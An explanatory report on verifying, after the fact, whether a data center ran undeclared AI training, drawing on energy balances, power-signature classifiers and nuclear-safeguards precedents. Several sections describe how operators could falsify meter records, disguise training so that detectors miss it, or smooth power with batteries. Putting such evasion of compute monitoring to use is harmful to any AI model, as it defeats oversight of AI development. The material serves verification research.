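Two weeks can have the same energy total even though the computers did different work. Suppose the reference facility's computers use 13,440 MWh in a week. They might have trained one model at a steady 81 MW, apart from a three-hour failure when they idled at 25 MW. Or they might have answered users' requests, drawing 70 MW before dawn and 90 MW in the afternoon. An operator who replaces the first power record with the second changes neither the week's energy nor its heat, so the balances don't reveal the substitution. The inspector has to compare the records hour by hour to detect it.

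### How cooling follows load and weather

Heat from the chips takes time to reach the cooling plant, because it first warms the air, metal and water in between. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) approximates the delay like this:

new cooling load = a × heat released now + (1 − a) × previous cooling load

Here a is the length of the time step divided by the site's thermal time constant. With a time constant of 15 minutes, if the heat from the halls suddenly drops from 85 to 26 MW, the plant receives about 48 MW after 15 minutes and 29 MW after 45 minutes. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) adds a dead time for water to travel through the pipes, but leaves testing against metered cooling power to future work. An inspector should therefore measure the lag on site, for example when the operator next shuts down a hall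 for maintenance.

A change in load can also briefly disturb the water temperature. In a simulation in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, a dry cooler's fan controller overcooled the water after each step in load, then brought it back to within 0.1 °C of its target in under seven minutes. Larger errors occurred only on the 31 days when the load changed level. A plant whose chillers controlled the temperature directly showed no such disturbance, so a missing disturbance is suspicious only at a site where load changes normally cause one.

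Cooling also depends on the weather. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) models a chiller whose coefficient of performance changes with the temperature of the tower water, which follows the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) models a trade-off between water and electricity, in which evaporating more water at a given computing load never increases the cooling power and usually lowers it. If a site's records show unusually little water use and cooling electricity in the same hot week, the operator needs to explain both.

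The cooling plant's electricity use is harder to predict than the heat it removes, because controllers switch chillers and fans on and off. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* included this switching and reduced the average error on the Marconi100 records to 23.52 kW, from 95.80 kW with a constant coefficient. A model fitted to one site can therefore capture much of the relationship that a constant coefficient misses.

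Outages and maintenance should appear in several records at once. When the grid fails, the utility's meter drops to zero, the UPS batteries discharge and the generators start. The chillers may stop for a few minutes, which lets the chilled water warm. When technicians service one chiller, the others take over its heat load. A power record that shows no change during an outage in the utility's log, or a chiller record that shows normal cooling on a day when a contractor billed for dismantling the chiller, suggests that somebody has replaced the readings.

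### One edited week

Suppose the steady training week ran from 8 to 14 June, and the operator overwrote its power readings with those from a week in April, when the site was serving users. The cooling log is genuine. If UPS losses add 5 percent to the heat from the computers, the inspector would find the following.

| Time | IT power in the edited record | Heat this implies | Heat in the cooling log |
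|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4 a.m. | 70 MW | 74 MW | 85 MW |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | 90 MW | 95 MW | 85 MW |
| Wednesday, 4 a.m. (training had failed) | 70 MW | 74 MW | 26 MW |
| Average for the week | 80 MW | 84 MW | 84 MW |

A miscalibrated meter could not cause this pattern. A flow meter that reads 3 percent high would raise the heat reading by about 2.5 MW at every hour, but here the reading is too high at night and too low in the afternoon. If the heat readings have a random error of 1 MW, hourly power and heat in honest records should have a correlation of about 0.99 over a week like this one. Here, the correlation would be close to zero on the six days without a failure.

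The inspector also has to consider innocent explanations for a flat daily curve. A wrong clock would shift the curve in time without flattening it, and the inspector can test for this by sliding one record against the other. The thermal lag is far too short to smooth out a daily cycle. A chilled-water tank could do so, since this would take only about 80 MWh of storage and the 10,000-cubic-metre tank considered earlier holds 93 MWh. But the tank would flatten only the load on the chillers, and readings from the pipes between the halls and the tank would still rise and fall with the computers.

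If the cooling log were also copied from April, power and heat would agree at every hour, so the inspector would compare the log with readings from a public weather station. Suppose the wet-bulb temperature was 11 °C on the April afternoons, when the towers cooled their water to 15 °C, and 21 °C in the June week. A cooling tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, yet the copied log would show water six degrees below it in June. The station's distance from the site might explain a degree or two of that difference, but not all six.

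Compressor power gives another check. It rises with the temperature of the water leaving the towers, at a rate that varies between chillers. Assuming 3 percent per degree, water at 25 °C instead of 15 °C should have raised the compressors' usual 11 MW by about 3 MW, but the copied log has no such increase. These checks can establish that the June records are false but not what the computers were doing, although many training runs would produce a steady load with one abrupt stop.

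### Signs of fabrication in the numbers

A repeated segment is the simplest sign to look for that somebody invented a series, and it can be found without a second record. Suppose a meter records the load every 15 minutes, rounded to 0.1 MW, and the readings vary randomly around a steady level with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. Two unrelated readings would then match about 5.6 percent of the time. For any given pair of starting points, the chance of eight matches in a row, or two hours, is about one in ten billion. An archive from March to August holds 17,664 readings, which gives about 156 million pairs of starting points, so about one genuine archive in 60 would contain such a match by chance.

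In real records, a high reading tends to follow another high one, so longer stretches will match by chance than if the readings were independent. Some archives also fill gaps by repeating the last value or copying the previous day. The inspector should therefore decide what length of match counts as suspicious by testing records from months that nobody doubts.

Invented readings can vary too independently from one to the next. If a meter's neighbouring readings normally have a correlation of 0.6, a month of 2,880 readings with a correlation near zero probably did not come from that meter, because chance would move the figure by only about 0.02. Small variations should also appear at more than one meter. When a feeder's load jumps by 0.3 MW, the switchboard above it should record about the same jump. Two series invented separately may have the right averages without sharing these variations.

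A record without faults may also be suspicious. Suppose an archive normally has five gaps a week from failed sensors and lost connections. If gaps occur independently, the chance of a week with none is 0.7 percent. Over 26 weeks, an honest site would still have a 16 percent chance of at least one such week, so a gap-free week is only a reason to look more closely. Real faults also come in clusters, which makes gap-free weeks more common than they would be if gaps were independent.

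Benford's law, the best-known digit test for fraud, is useless here because it describes first digits in figures that span several orders of magnitude, and the reference facility's IT power nearly always starts with 7, 8 or 9. The last digit is more informative, because it should take all ten values about equally often if the readings vary by much more than the rounding step. If someone typed in figures and ended 14 percent of them in 0 and another 14 percent in 5, the excess would be obvious in 2,880 readings but would usually go unnoticed in 60. Software can generate false readings with perfectly even last digits, and genuine readings can have uneven ones if the meter counts energy in fixed steps, so the inspector should compare the digits with those from the same meter in other months.

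Power-plant emissions monitoring offers a precedent, since plants must measure their own emissions and can save money by under-reporting them. EPA's *Control Chart Methodology for Detecting Under-reported Emissions* (2016) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency screens carbon dioxide readings from coal-fired units every quarter. The agency looks for variation beyond what a stable process would produce, which may mean that outside air is leaking into the sampling line and diluting the gas. An inspector could chart a data hall's daily ratio of heat to electricity in the same way. With alarm limits at three standard deviations, accurate records would trigger about one false alarm a year. If daily errors are independent, a lasting change of two standard deviations would have an 82 percent chance of triggering an alarm within ten days.

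These rates are calculated, and it is unclear how often such screening catches deliberate falsification. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) judged the screening effective but found that checks on the instruments could be stronger. This matters when someone tampers with an instrument. LexBlog describes a case in which the EPA accused two defendants of making a plant's monitor record falsely low oxygen and nitrogen oxide readings on four occasions. Readings falsified at the monitor may have natural-looking noise and digits, so only a comparison with another instrument is likely to expose them.

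Prosecutions also can't provide a detection rate, because they include only the cases that somebody noticed. To measure one for data centers, researchers would have to hide weeks of falsified records in genuine archives and count how many of those weeks an inspector finds. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

### Telling training from inference

An operator can leave every reading unaltered but mislabel the work. The inspector then has to judge from the power readings whether the computers were training models or serving users.

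Training and inference loads should look different over hours and days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large and fairly constant load at hourly resolution, and inference as a load that varies with user demand through the day and the week. How much inference varies is uncertain. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts it at 90 to 100 percent of capacity in business hours and 45 to 50 percent before dawn. The synthetic profiles in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) are much flatter, with average power at 92.28 percent of the peak for inference and 98.68 percent for training.

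A busy site may show even less of a daily pattern. In the simulations in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, the daily rhythm faded as utilization rose because the servers were already full. An operator can also run bulk inference at any hour, since no users are waiting. A flat load therefore needs explaining if it is labelled as a chat service, but is consistent with bulk inference.

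The differences between training and inference are more distinctive over seconds. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), the chips calculate how to change the parameters (the backward pass), and the optimizer updates them. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips must also exchange results at the same moments, and their power dips together, typically about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that training Llama 3.1 405B caused sudden power swings of tens of megawatts.

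In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then fitted a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings from labelled examples. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models not used to train it. The optimizer update was especially recognizable because it is quieter than the other phases. But the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the word-by-word writing of answers that takes up much of a real service's time.

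In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier was right about 98 percent of the time and mislabelled 3.06 percent of other work as training. The method needs no extra sensor, but its readings, like the counters that Pedersen and colleagues used, are only as trustworthy as the operator's software.

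Rahman and Tajdari also compared the GPU's power readings on one desktop computer with those from a smart plug at the wall. Ordinary AI and scientific workloads used 68 to 80 W beyond what the GPU reported. Some disguised training used 180 to 230 W more, because it kept the main processor busy. An inspector with past readings from both chips and racks could look for a similar excess.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a chip doing its declared work, then flagged anything unlike those recordings. The method therefore needs no examples of hidden training. On 23.4 hours of current from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day, with a median delay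 of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Those 8.8 hours were mostly idle time. They included less than half an hour of inference, which raised no alarms but is too short to rule out several alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs missing from the declaration set off the alarm almost continuously.

The main weakness of Kimpson's method is the reference recording. If the recording leaves out idle time, the monitor raises alarms almost continuously whenever the chip is idle, which at least reveals the mistake. Other errors produce no warning. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to train the program on normal work, but present in those used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training that takes place during the recording can cause the same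 failure. A verifier can test the monitor by running known training. The working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent, but in some cases a monitor passed this test and still missed better-hidden training.

These three studies measured individual chips, but an inspector is more likely to have a meter for a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated such a meter and tracked the once-a-second cycle as its speed drifted. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Because it detects the cycle and not the training itself, bulk inference, a scientific program or a chip's own power controller could trigger it by producing a similar cycle. It would also detect any small training jobs the site is allowed to run. Energy totals might show how large those jobs were, but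 Kimpson and colleagues found that such totals put only loose limits on the amount of computation.

| Study | Readings per second | Undisguised work | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 98% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Kimpson | 200,000 | All training flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
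| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (simulated) | 20 | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute windows, at least 87% of runs within a day |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other because each study tested different disguises. Kimpson didn't test the kind of disguise that most reduced detection in the other two single-chip studies, and none of his disguises adapted to the detector. The simulated method missed most five-minute windows but caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a day, because a long run gives the inspector many chances to detect it. In small-scale tests, the disguises that worked best against this method also raised the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 percent.

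False alarms would be a serious problem at a large site. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so with a 3.06 percent error rate each chip would raise about 88 false alarms a day. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean nearly 9,000 an hour across the reference facility's 77,000 accelerators. The inspector could choose to respond only when thousands of chips raise alarms together, as they should in a large run. This works if errors on different chips are independent, but a software update could affect all the chips at once.

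### What survives in an old archive

Averaging removes the fast pattern that these methods depend on. If a meter averages its readings over τ seconds, a cycle that repeats f times a second shrinks to the fraction

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its original size, which is never more than 1/(πfτ). The worked run of 42 MW might dip by 30 percent in each cycle, or about 13 MW. If the cycle repeats once a second, at most 69 kW of the dip remains in a one-minute average and less than 5 kW in a 15-minute average. The error at the reference facility's intake meter is about 350 kW, and a reading every 15 minutes could not reveal a one-second rhythm anyway.

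Detection with the simulated site meter failed well before that point. It was nearly complete at two readings a second, fell to 33 percent at one, and was no better than chance at one every two seconds. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32 percent, even with 20 readings a second. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, accuracy was still 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, the slowest rate they tried. No study in the table tested readings more than two seconds apart.

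Some building systems keep only one reading every 15 minutes, so an inspector could not apply any of these methods to their records from months earlier. Chip logs may be more detailed. The production cluster that Pedersen and colleagues studied kept readings every 30 seconds, enough to show which chips were busy and how much memory they used. That might be enough to separate AI from other work. But to tell training from inference, Rahman and Tajdari's proposed classifier ignores these levels and uses rhythm and second-to-second changes, which a 30-second log doesn't contain.

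Fifteen-minute readings still show slower features, such as whether a load rose and fell with users' daily activity, and when it started and ended. They can also show abrupt stops. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes facility power falling within seconds towards an idle level of 20 to 25 percent, then recovering just as fast. If the run in the worked example fell from 42 to 10 MW for five minutes, the 15-minute average would drop by nearly 11 MW and the hourly average by 2.7 MW. A 30-second pause would lower the 15-minute average by about 1 MW and would probably be undetectable in the hourly average.

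Inference servers work largely independently, so thousands of them should seldom stop at once. Several weeks of steady load, broken by sudden stops across many racks, would therefore be evidence that the load was mislabelled as ordinary inference. This evidence is weaker than the percentages in the table, because network faults and software updates can also stop many servers together, and nobody has measured how often real inference sites produce this pattern.

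Future inspections would need a suitable meter installed before the period in question. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a site meter should take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Meters that filter out fast variations before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second. The verifier should own the meter and place it between the computers and any battery that smooths their power, since a large enough battery could hide the cycle completely.

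Storing these readings would take little space, since a site meter recording ten four-byte readings a second produces about 1.3 gigabytes a year. Recording current at every chip would take far more. At Kimpson's sampling rate, one chip produces about 35 gigabytes a day, and the reference facility would produce about 2.7 million gigabytes a day. Kimpson reduces each five-second window to 25 numbers. Keeping only those numbers would cut the site's total to about 130 gigabytes a day, but nobody could then apply a new method to the original signal.

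Kimpson's method would also need reference recordings from the period being checked, made while a verifier confirmed that no training was running. They should cover every declared workload and several days, because with a short reference from one day, the method wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. To make later tampering detectable, the verifier could store a cryptographic hash of each day's file, a short code calculated from its contents, outside the operator's control. Any change to the file would produce a different hash.

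## Investigating a discrepancy, with cases from nuclear inspection

An alarm means only that two records disagree by more than measurement error usually explains. Most possible causes are mundane, so it makes sense for an inspector to start with those that are easy to check and imply no wrongdoing. A sensible order is to check the arithmetic and clocks first, then the meters, then whether any loads or supplies are missing from the account. Interviews, a site search and a request to re-run declared work come last.

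Suppose an inspector takes the reference facility's intake meter readings for 90 days, subtracts the cooling plant's consumption and outdoor losses, and finds that 181 GWh went into the halls and the UPS. Flow and temperature readings indicate that the chilled water carried away 199 GWh over the same period. The 18 GWh gap averages 8.3 MW and is about three standard deviations. Either a concealed run of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s or a single faulty thermometer could explain it.

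### Working through the innocent explanations

The IAEA handbook has inspectors trace entries in the records to their source, and source readings back to the records. Tracing to the source catches figures with no reading behind them, and tracing back catches readings missing from the records. If the operator's spreadsheet omitted a secondary supply averaging 5 MW, that would account for 10.8 GWh of the gap. Mismatched clocks can't explain much of it, since each day of offset between the records shifts only about 2 GWh. Many meters also keep a lifetime total, so the inspector can subtract the total on an old invoice from the total now on the meter and compare the difference with the sum of the logged readings. These checks can rule out mistakes made after the meter took its reading, but not an error in the reading itself.

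The inspector checks the meters next. Chilled water flows at 2,000 kilograms per second, so an error of 1°C in the measured temperature rise would change the calculated heat removal by 8.4 MW, enough to explain the whole gap. If the error is still present, a portable calibrated sensor would reveal it quickly. If a technician replaced the sensor in August, the inspector needs the maintenance log and, if someone kept it, the old sensor.

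How the gap varies also helps identify its cause. A flow meter that reads 10 percent high produces a gap of about 7 MW when the halls give off 70 MW and 9 MW when they give off 90. With a faulty temperature sensor, the gap varies with the pump flow instead. A forgotten load that runs all the time leaves a constant gap. A training run leaves a gap that starts and stops, but so does a sensor that fails in April and is replaced in June.

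If the meters are accurate, equipment may have heated the chilled water using power that did not pass through the intake meter. Backup generators can supply such power, but monthly one-hour tests in which they run the whole site would supply only 0.3 GWh a quarter. Supplying 18 GWh would take about 5.4 million litres of diesel, and the fuel supplier would have invoices for it. An unmetered feeder is more plausible, and the inspector can use the single-line diagram and a clamp meter to look for one.

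Construction power has the opposite effect. Contractors' tools and site cabins draw electricity through the intake but release their heat outdoors, so recorded electricity exceeds recorded heat. A crew drawing 1 MW all quarter would offset 2.2 GWh of real excess heat. Engineers often test a new hall before its servers arrive by running large electric heaters, called load banks. The recorded electricity and heat then agree, but there is no computing to declare. Such a test could explain IT energy for which the history lists no work, and a rental invoice and a test report should exist to confirm it.

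Failed equipment can cause either kind of gap. An intake meter that stopped for a week would miss 16.8 GWh, but the archive should then show a blank, a row of zeros or a frozen value. Servers that repeatedly crash and restart use energy without finishing any work, and repair tickets should identify them.

An explanation can be true and still not account for the gap. For example, running the generators in June can't explain a gap that was already there in April. The inspector should check that each proposed cause fits the dates, size and direction of the gap, and then recalculate the balance with that cause removed.

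### Interviews, the site and re-running the work

Technicians can often settle a small question in minutes, such as why a chiller was off on a particular day. For the larger question of whether a known data center hosted an undeclared run, Baker and colleagues list the people who would know. They include the engineers who worked on the run, others whose permitted work was altered to hide it, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the computers. An employee could read what the operator declared about the employee's own work and say whether it is right. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a room where neither the operator's representative nor the inspector's can see the screen, which makes it harder to intimidate the employee.

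A credible admission could end the investigation, but consistent denials rule out very little because the people interviewed may be good liars. The operator might also send the wrong people, so Baker and colleagues would test whether each person has the knowledge their supposed job requires.

A site search at this stage can concentrate on the few rooms where the internal balances locate the discrepancy. A search in October can show whether an extra feeder is installed then, but it can't rule out one that was removed in September, although spare breakers, empty cable trays and contractors' invoices may point to it.

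Re-running declared work is most useful when the meters agree with one another but the declared computation doesn't explain the IT energy. It wouldn't help with the example's 18 GWh gap between heat and electricity. The operator must still have the code, the data and a record of any random choices the program made. Even then, the results can differ, because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly, and because some models' output for one input depends on which other inputs they process with it. Baker and colleagues think that inference can be made exactly repeatable if both sides control for such effects. If nobody did so during the original run, a small mismatch months later doesn't show that the declaration was false.

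They estimate that storing inference data adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a harder problem than storage cost, and one safeguard they list is to keep the data for only a few days. An inspector who arrived in October could then not re-run any work from March, because the data would be gone.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work produces the declared results, and it lets the inspector measure how much energy the work takes. If the sampled jobs use half as much energy as the history records for them, the other half still needs explaining. A match doesn't show that the work ran in May, or that nothing else ran alongside it.

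### Escalation

All of this assumes an operator who answers questions. Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly forceful options for findings that remain ambiguous.

The mildest response to a discrepancy is a request for clarification. Studies of arms control describe permanent consultative commissions of experts from the parties, which helped resolve ambiguities and minor technical violations. The next option is a focused investigation of the site, activity or people in question, with more frequent random sampling and more analysts. This costs too much to do everywhere, and the operator bears some of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

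The inspectors could then use more intrusive methods than the agreement would normally allow. Compliance tests could report more than a yes or no, more people could see the declarations, and eventually the inspectors might read the operator's code themselves. In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of its AI computers while the investigation continues. The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from several ambiguous ones.

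Baker and colleagues warn that a pause could be very expensive. In another calculation they price an H100 at $2 an hour, and at that price 77,000 idle accelerators would cost about $3.7 million a day. When an inquiry concerns past months, a pause comes too late to stop a run that has already finished, but it does stop one still in progress and lets the inspector check the temperature sensors for an offset while the servers are off.

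### What happened in nuclear cases

Nuclear inspectors have had decades of practice at this, and their discrepancies have been slow to resolve.

| Case | Size of the discrepancy | Time to resolve | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's 1992 declaration | Never established | Unresolved | Nothing |
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | About 69 kg of plutonium | More than two years after it became public | Opening the equipment and recovering the plutonium |
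| THORP, United Kingdom | About 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium | 34 days from the first clear signal, about nine months from the start of the leak | A camera |

North Korea's case is the closest parallel to a falsified data-center history. In May 1992 it declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the site, including dust from the equipment. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two shows the date of the last separation. The samples indicated several dates, but North Korea had declared only one separation. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

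In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and the following month announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. US intelligence thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two weapons, but nobody ever measured it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, which would at least give inspectors something to report when they can't get in.

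The laboratory results were especially valuable because North Korea couldn't edit them. A data center has few traces that its operator can't edit. Lifetime totals on electricity meters and hour counters on pumps come closest, but a replacement meter or counter starts from zero.

At the Tokai plant, which made reactor fuel containing plutonium, the missing material was still inside the building. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes how powder stuck to equipment in the sealed gloveboxes where staff handled it. The operator and specialists from Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, built an instrument to measure this plutonium without dismantling anything, but its overall uncertainty was about 15 percent. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, and 15 percent of that is more than 10 kg. So even if all 69 kg was stuck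 in the gloveboxes, the IAEA couldn't exclude with 95 percent confidence that 8 kg, one significant quantity, had been lost.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator objected. According to Lyman, this dispute continued until a Washington advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of this kind of material within one month.

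An innocent explanation can therefore be correct but reassure no one until somebody measures the material. At another plant in Tokai, which reprocessed spent fuel, Japan announced in January 2003 a cumulative difference of 206 kg between the plutonium that should have arrived in the fuel and the amount measured. A few months later it reduced this to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman questions how Japan could know these figures so precisely when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure. An operator who attributes 18 GWh to inefficient cooling and faulty servers is likewise asking inspectors to trust figures that are hard to check.

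Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, also describe a French case in which the operator underestimated how much plutonium was left in a plant. When the fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg remained in the gloveboxes. By 2009, with the cleanup still under way, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission projected that the total might reach 39 kg. There was no sign of theft, but an accounting error of 31 kg could have hidden one.

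Their Iranian example involves experiments conducted between 1995 and 2002. In 2011 the IAEA checked the natural uranium left from them, and its measurements differed from the operator's declaration by 19.8 kg. Further analysis and clarifications from Iran had reduced the difference by August 2012, but the two sides had not fully resolved it by early 2013.

### THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, or THORP, dissolved spent fuel at Sellafield in northwest England. Around July 2004, a pipe leading to one of its measuring tanks began to crack, and radioactive liquid collected on the floor of a sealed cell. Nuclear Engineering International gives a timeline based on the operator's inquiry.

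The staff compared the amount of nuclear material in the incoming fuel with the amount recovered, and normally expected the two to agree within 0.45 percent. For fuel processed in July and August 2004, the difference was 0.59 percent. On 17 March 2005, the next batch showed a difference of 3 percent. An independent check confirmed this figure, but staff blamed the complexity of the calculation, and early figures for a third batch seemed to show no significant loss. The final result for the first batch arrived on 13 April and showed a difference of 3.9 percent, and the final result for the third arrived the next day and showed 9 percent.

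On 15 April, managers asked for a camera inspection to be done that weekend. The operations managers hadn't heard the reason for it and put it off. The camera showed the liquid on 20 April.

There had been evidence of the leak elsewhere in the plant for months. A sample taken on 28 August 2004 from the sump under the tanks contained 50.1 grams of uranium per litre, although the plant's design assumed a clean sump. The computer link from the laboratory was down, so staff faxed the result, and nobody entered it in the system until after the leak was discovered. On 15 January 2005 the cell warmed by 3 °C, but operators didn't normally watch that temperature. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), the sump's level gauge gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated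 two. The gauge showed a normal level at the time of the camera inspection, but when staff reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres.

Every employee the inquiry interviewed had believed that such a large loss had to be a paperwork error. That was a reasonable first guess on 17 March, but the independent check had made it much less likely, and staff should have looked in the sump next. A data-center inspector could make the same mistake by blaming a gap on a faulty flow meter, which is usually the most likely explanation, before anyone has tested the meter. Setting a deadline for each innocent explanation, after which the investigation moves on regardless, would reduce this risk.

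Lyman says 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium leaked, while World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the UK safety regulator's later figures of about 22 tonnes and 160 kg. Nobody had stolen anything, and the liquid never left the cell. Nobody could have established this from the accounts alone, because a leak and a theft leave the same shortfall.

The delay was expensive. The U.S. Department of Energy expected the cleanup to cost more than $500 million, and Nuclear Engineering International reported lost revenue of £1 million a day. A court later fined the operator £500,000 plus costs. The regulator's investigation produced 55 recommendations and actions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

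### Heat monitors at research reactors

The closest physical precedent for checking a data center's heat is at research reactors. The IAEA has installed monitors at some of them to measure the coolant's flow and temperature. It uses these measurements to calculate the reactor's power and check whether the reactor ran as declared. Fishman (2024) describes the same calculation for the McMaster Nuclear Reactor, a 5 MW research reactor in Canada, using the coolant's mass flow and its temperatures at the inlet and outlet. At 5 MW, a flow of about 120 kilograms a second would warm the water by 10 K.

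A reactor's power limits how much plutonium it can make. With natural uranium fuel, a reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A 25 MW reactor running for 330 days a year would therefore make about 8 kg, one significant quantity. If the operator declared 15 MW, 3.3 kg a year would go undeclared, and the coolant would carry two-thirds more heat than the declaration implied.

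This works better at a reactor than it would at a data center. An error of 3 percent in the heat from a 25 MW reactor corresponds to only about 0.25 kg of plutonium a year, far below the amount the IAEA is looking for. At the reference facility, 3 percent of a quarter's heat is 5.4 GWh, which could power a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s. The relation between heat and plutonium is also fairly stable for a given reactor and fuel, whereas the energy per operation varies greatly with how a chip does the work. The IAEA also has its own instruments in place while the reactor is running, but an inspector who arrives at a data center after the computing is done has to rely on the operator's instruments.

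### Miller's argument and the reply

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether accounting could ever meet the IAEA's goals at a large plant. His example was the reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan, which would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman retells the argument, as do Kuperman and colleagues.

The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, about 0.1 percent of what the plant would process in a year. Measurement errors at such plants are around 1 percent. With one balance a year and the usual alarm level, the smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95 percent probability was 246 kg, more than 30 times the target amount. This implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg and a standard deviation of 75 kg in the balance. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would then be about 6 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate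 of 5 percent.

Miller thought three improvements could change this conclusion: more precise measurements in the chemical process, better measurement of plutonium in waste, and weekly balances. Weekly balances have the clearest effect. If the plant ran for 50 weeks a year, about 150 kg would pass through each week, and with an error of 1 percent the detectable loss would be 4.9 kg, before allowing for errors in measuring the stock. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances depend on less precise instruments that measure plutonium inside working equipment. Lyman found in 2005 that the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent for a reprocessing plant.

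Data centers don't have this problem. They store almost no energy, so an inspector with suitable records can close the energy balance every day without stopping operations.

The usual reply to Miller is that inspectors don't have to rely on accounting alone. Taking 8 kg of plutonium requires opening a tank or carrying a container through a door, and a seal or camera can detect that as well at a large plant as at a small one. Process monitoring, which tracks levels and flows inside the plant, can reveal an unusual transfer soon after it happens. Kuperman and colleagues report that reprocessing plants have put seals on plutonium tanks and cameras over fuel pools. They also quote Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho. She accepted that a 1 percent error there amounts to 80 kg of plutonium, and called for additional measures, many of which inspectors could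 carry out during random, short-notice visits.

Kuperman and colleagues aren't persuaded. They say that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals or cameras to cover, and that the additional measures Johnson called for had not been put into practice by 2014. One monitoring system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6 percent. They also object to the IAEA relaxing its checks at declared plants once it concludes that a country has no secret ones, because that conclusion may be wrong.

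The THORP case gives some support to both sides. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, said near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. After the leak, the operator said the accounting system wasn't designed to track material in anything like real time. Euratom had access to the operator's accounts and, apparently, to process data, but Lyman found no indication that it had noticed the loss any sooner. So the monitoring failed in practice. But the sump sample had contained the evidence more than six months before the accounts gave a clear signal, as supporters of process monitoring would expect, and most of the failure was due to people not reading or believing the results.

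Miller's calculation seems sound within its limits, and the reply depends on how well people maintain the other measures. The reply also applies only partly to computing. A concealed run doesn't require anyone to carry material out of the building, since the finished model can be sent over a network. Cameras can help show that the chips stayed in place, but not what they computed. Fast power metering would be a closer equivalent of process monitoring, using instruments installed before the run began.

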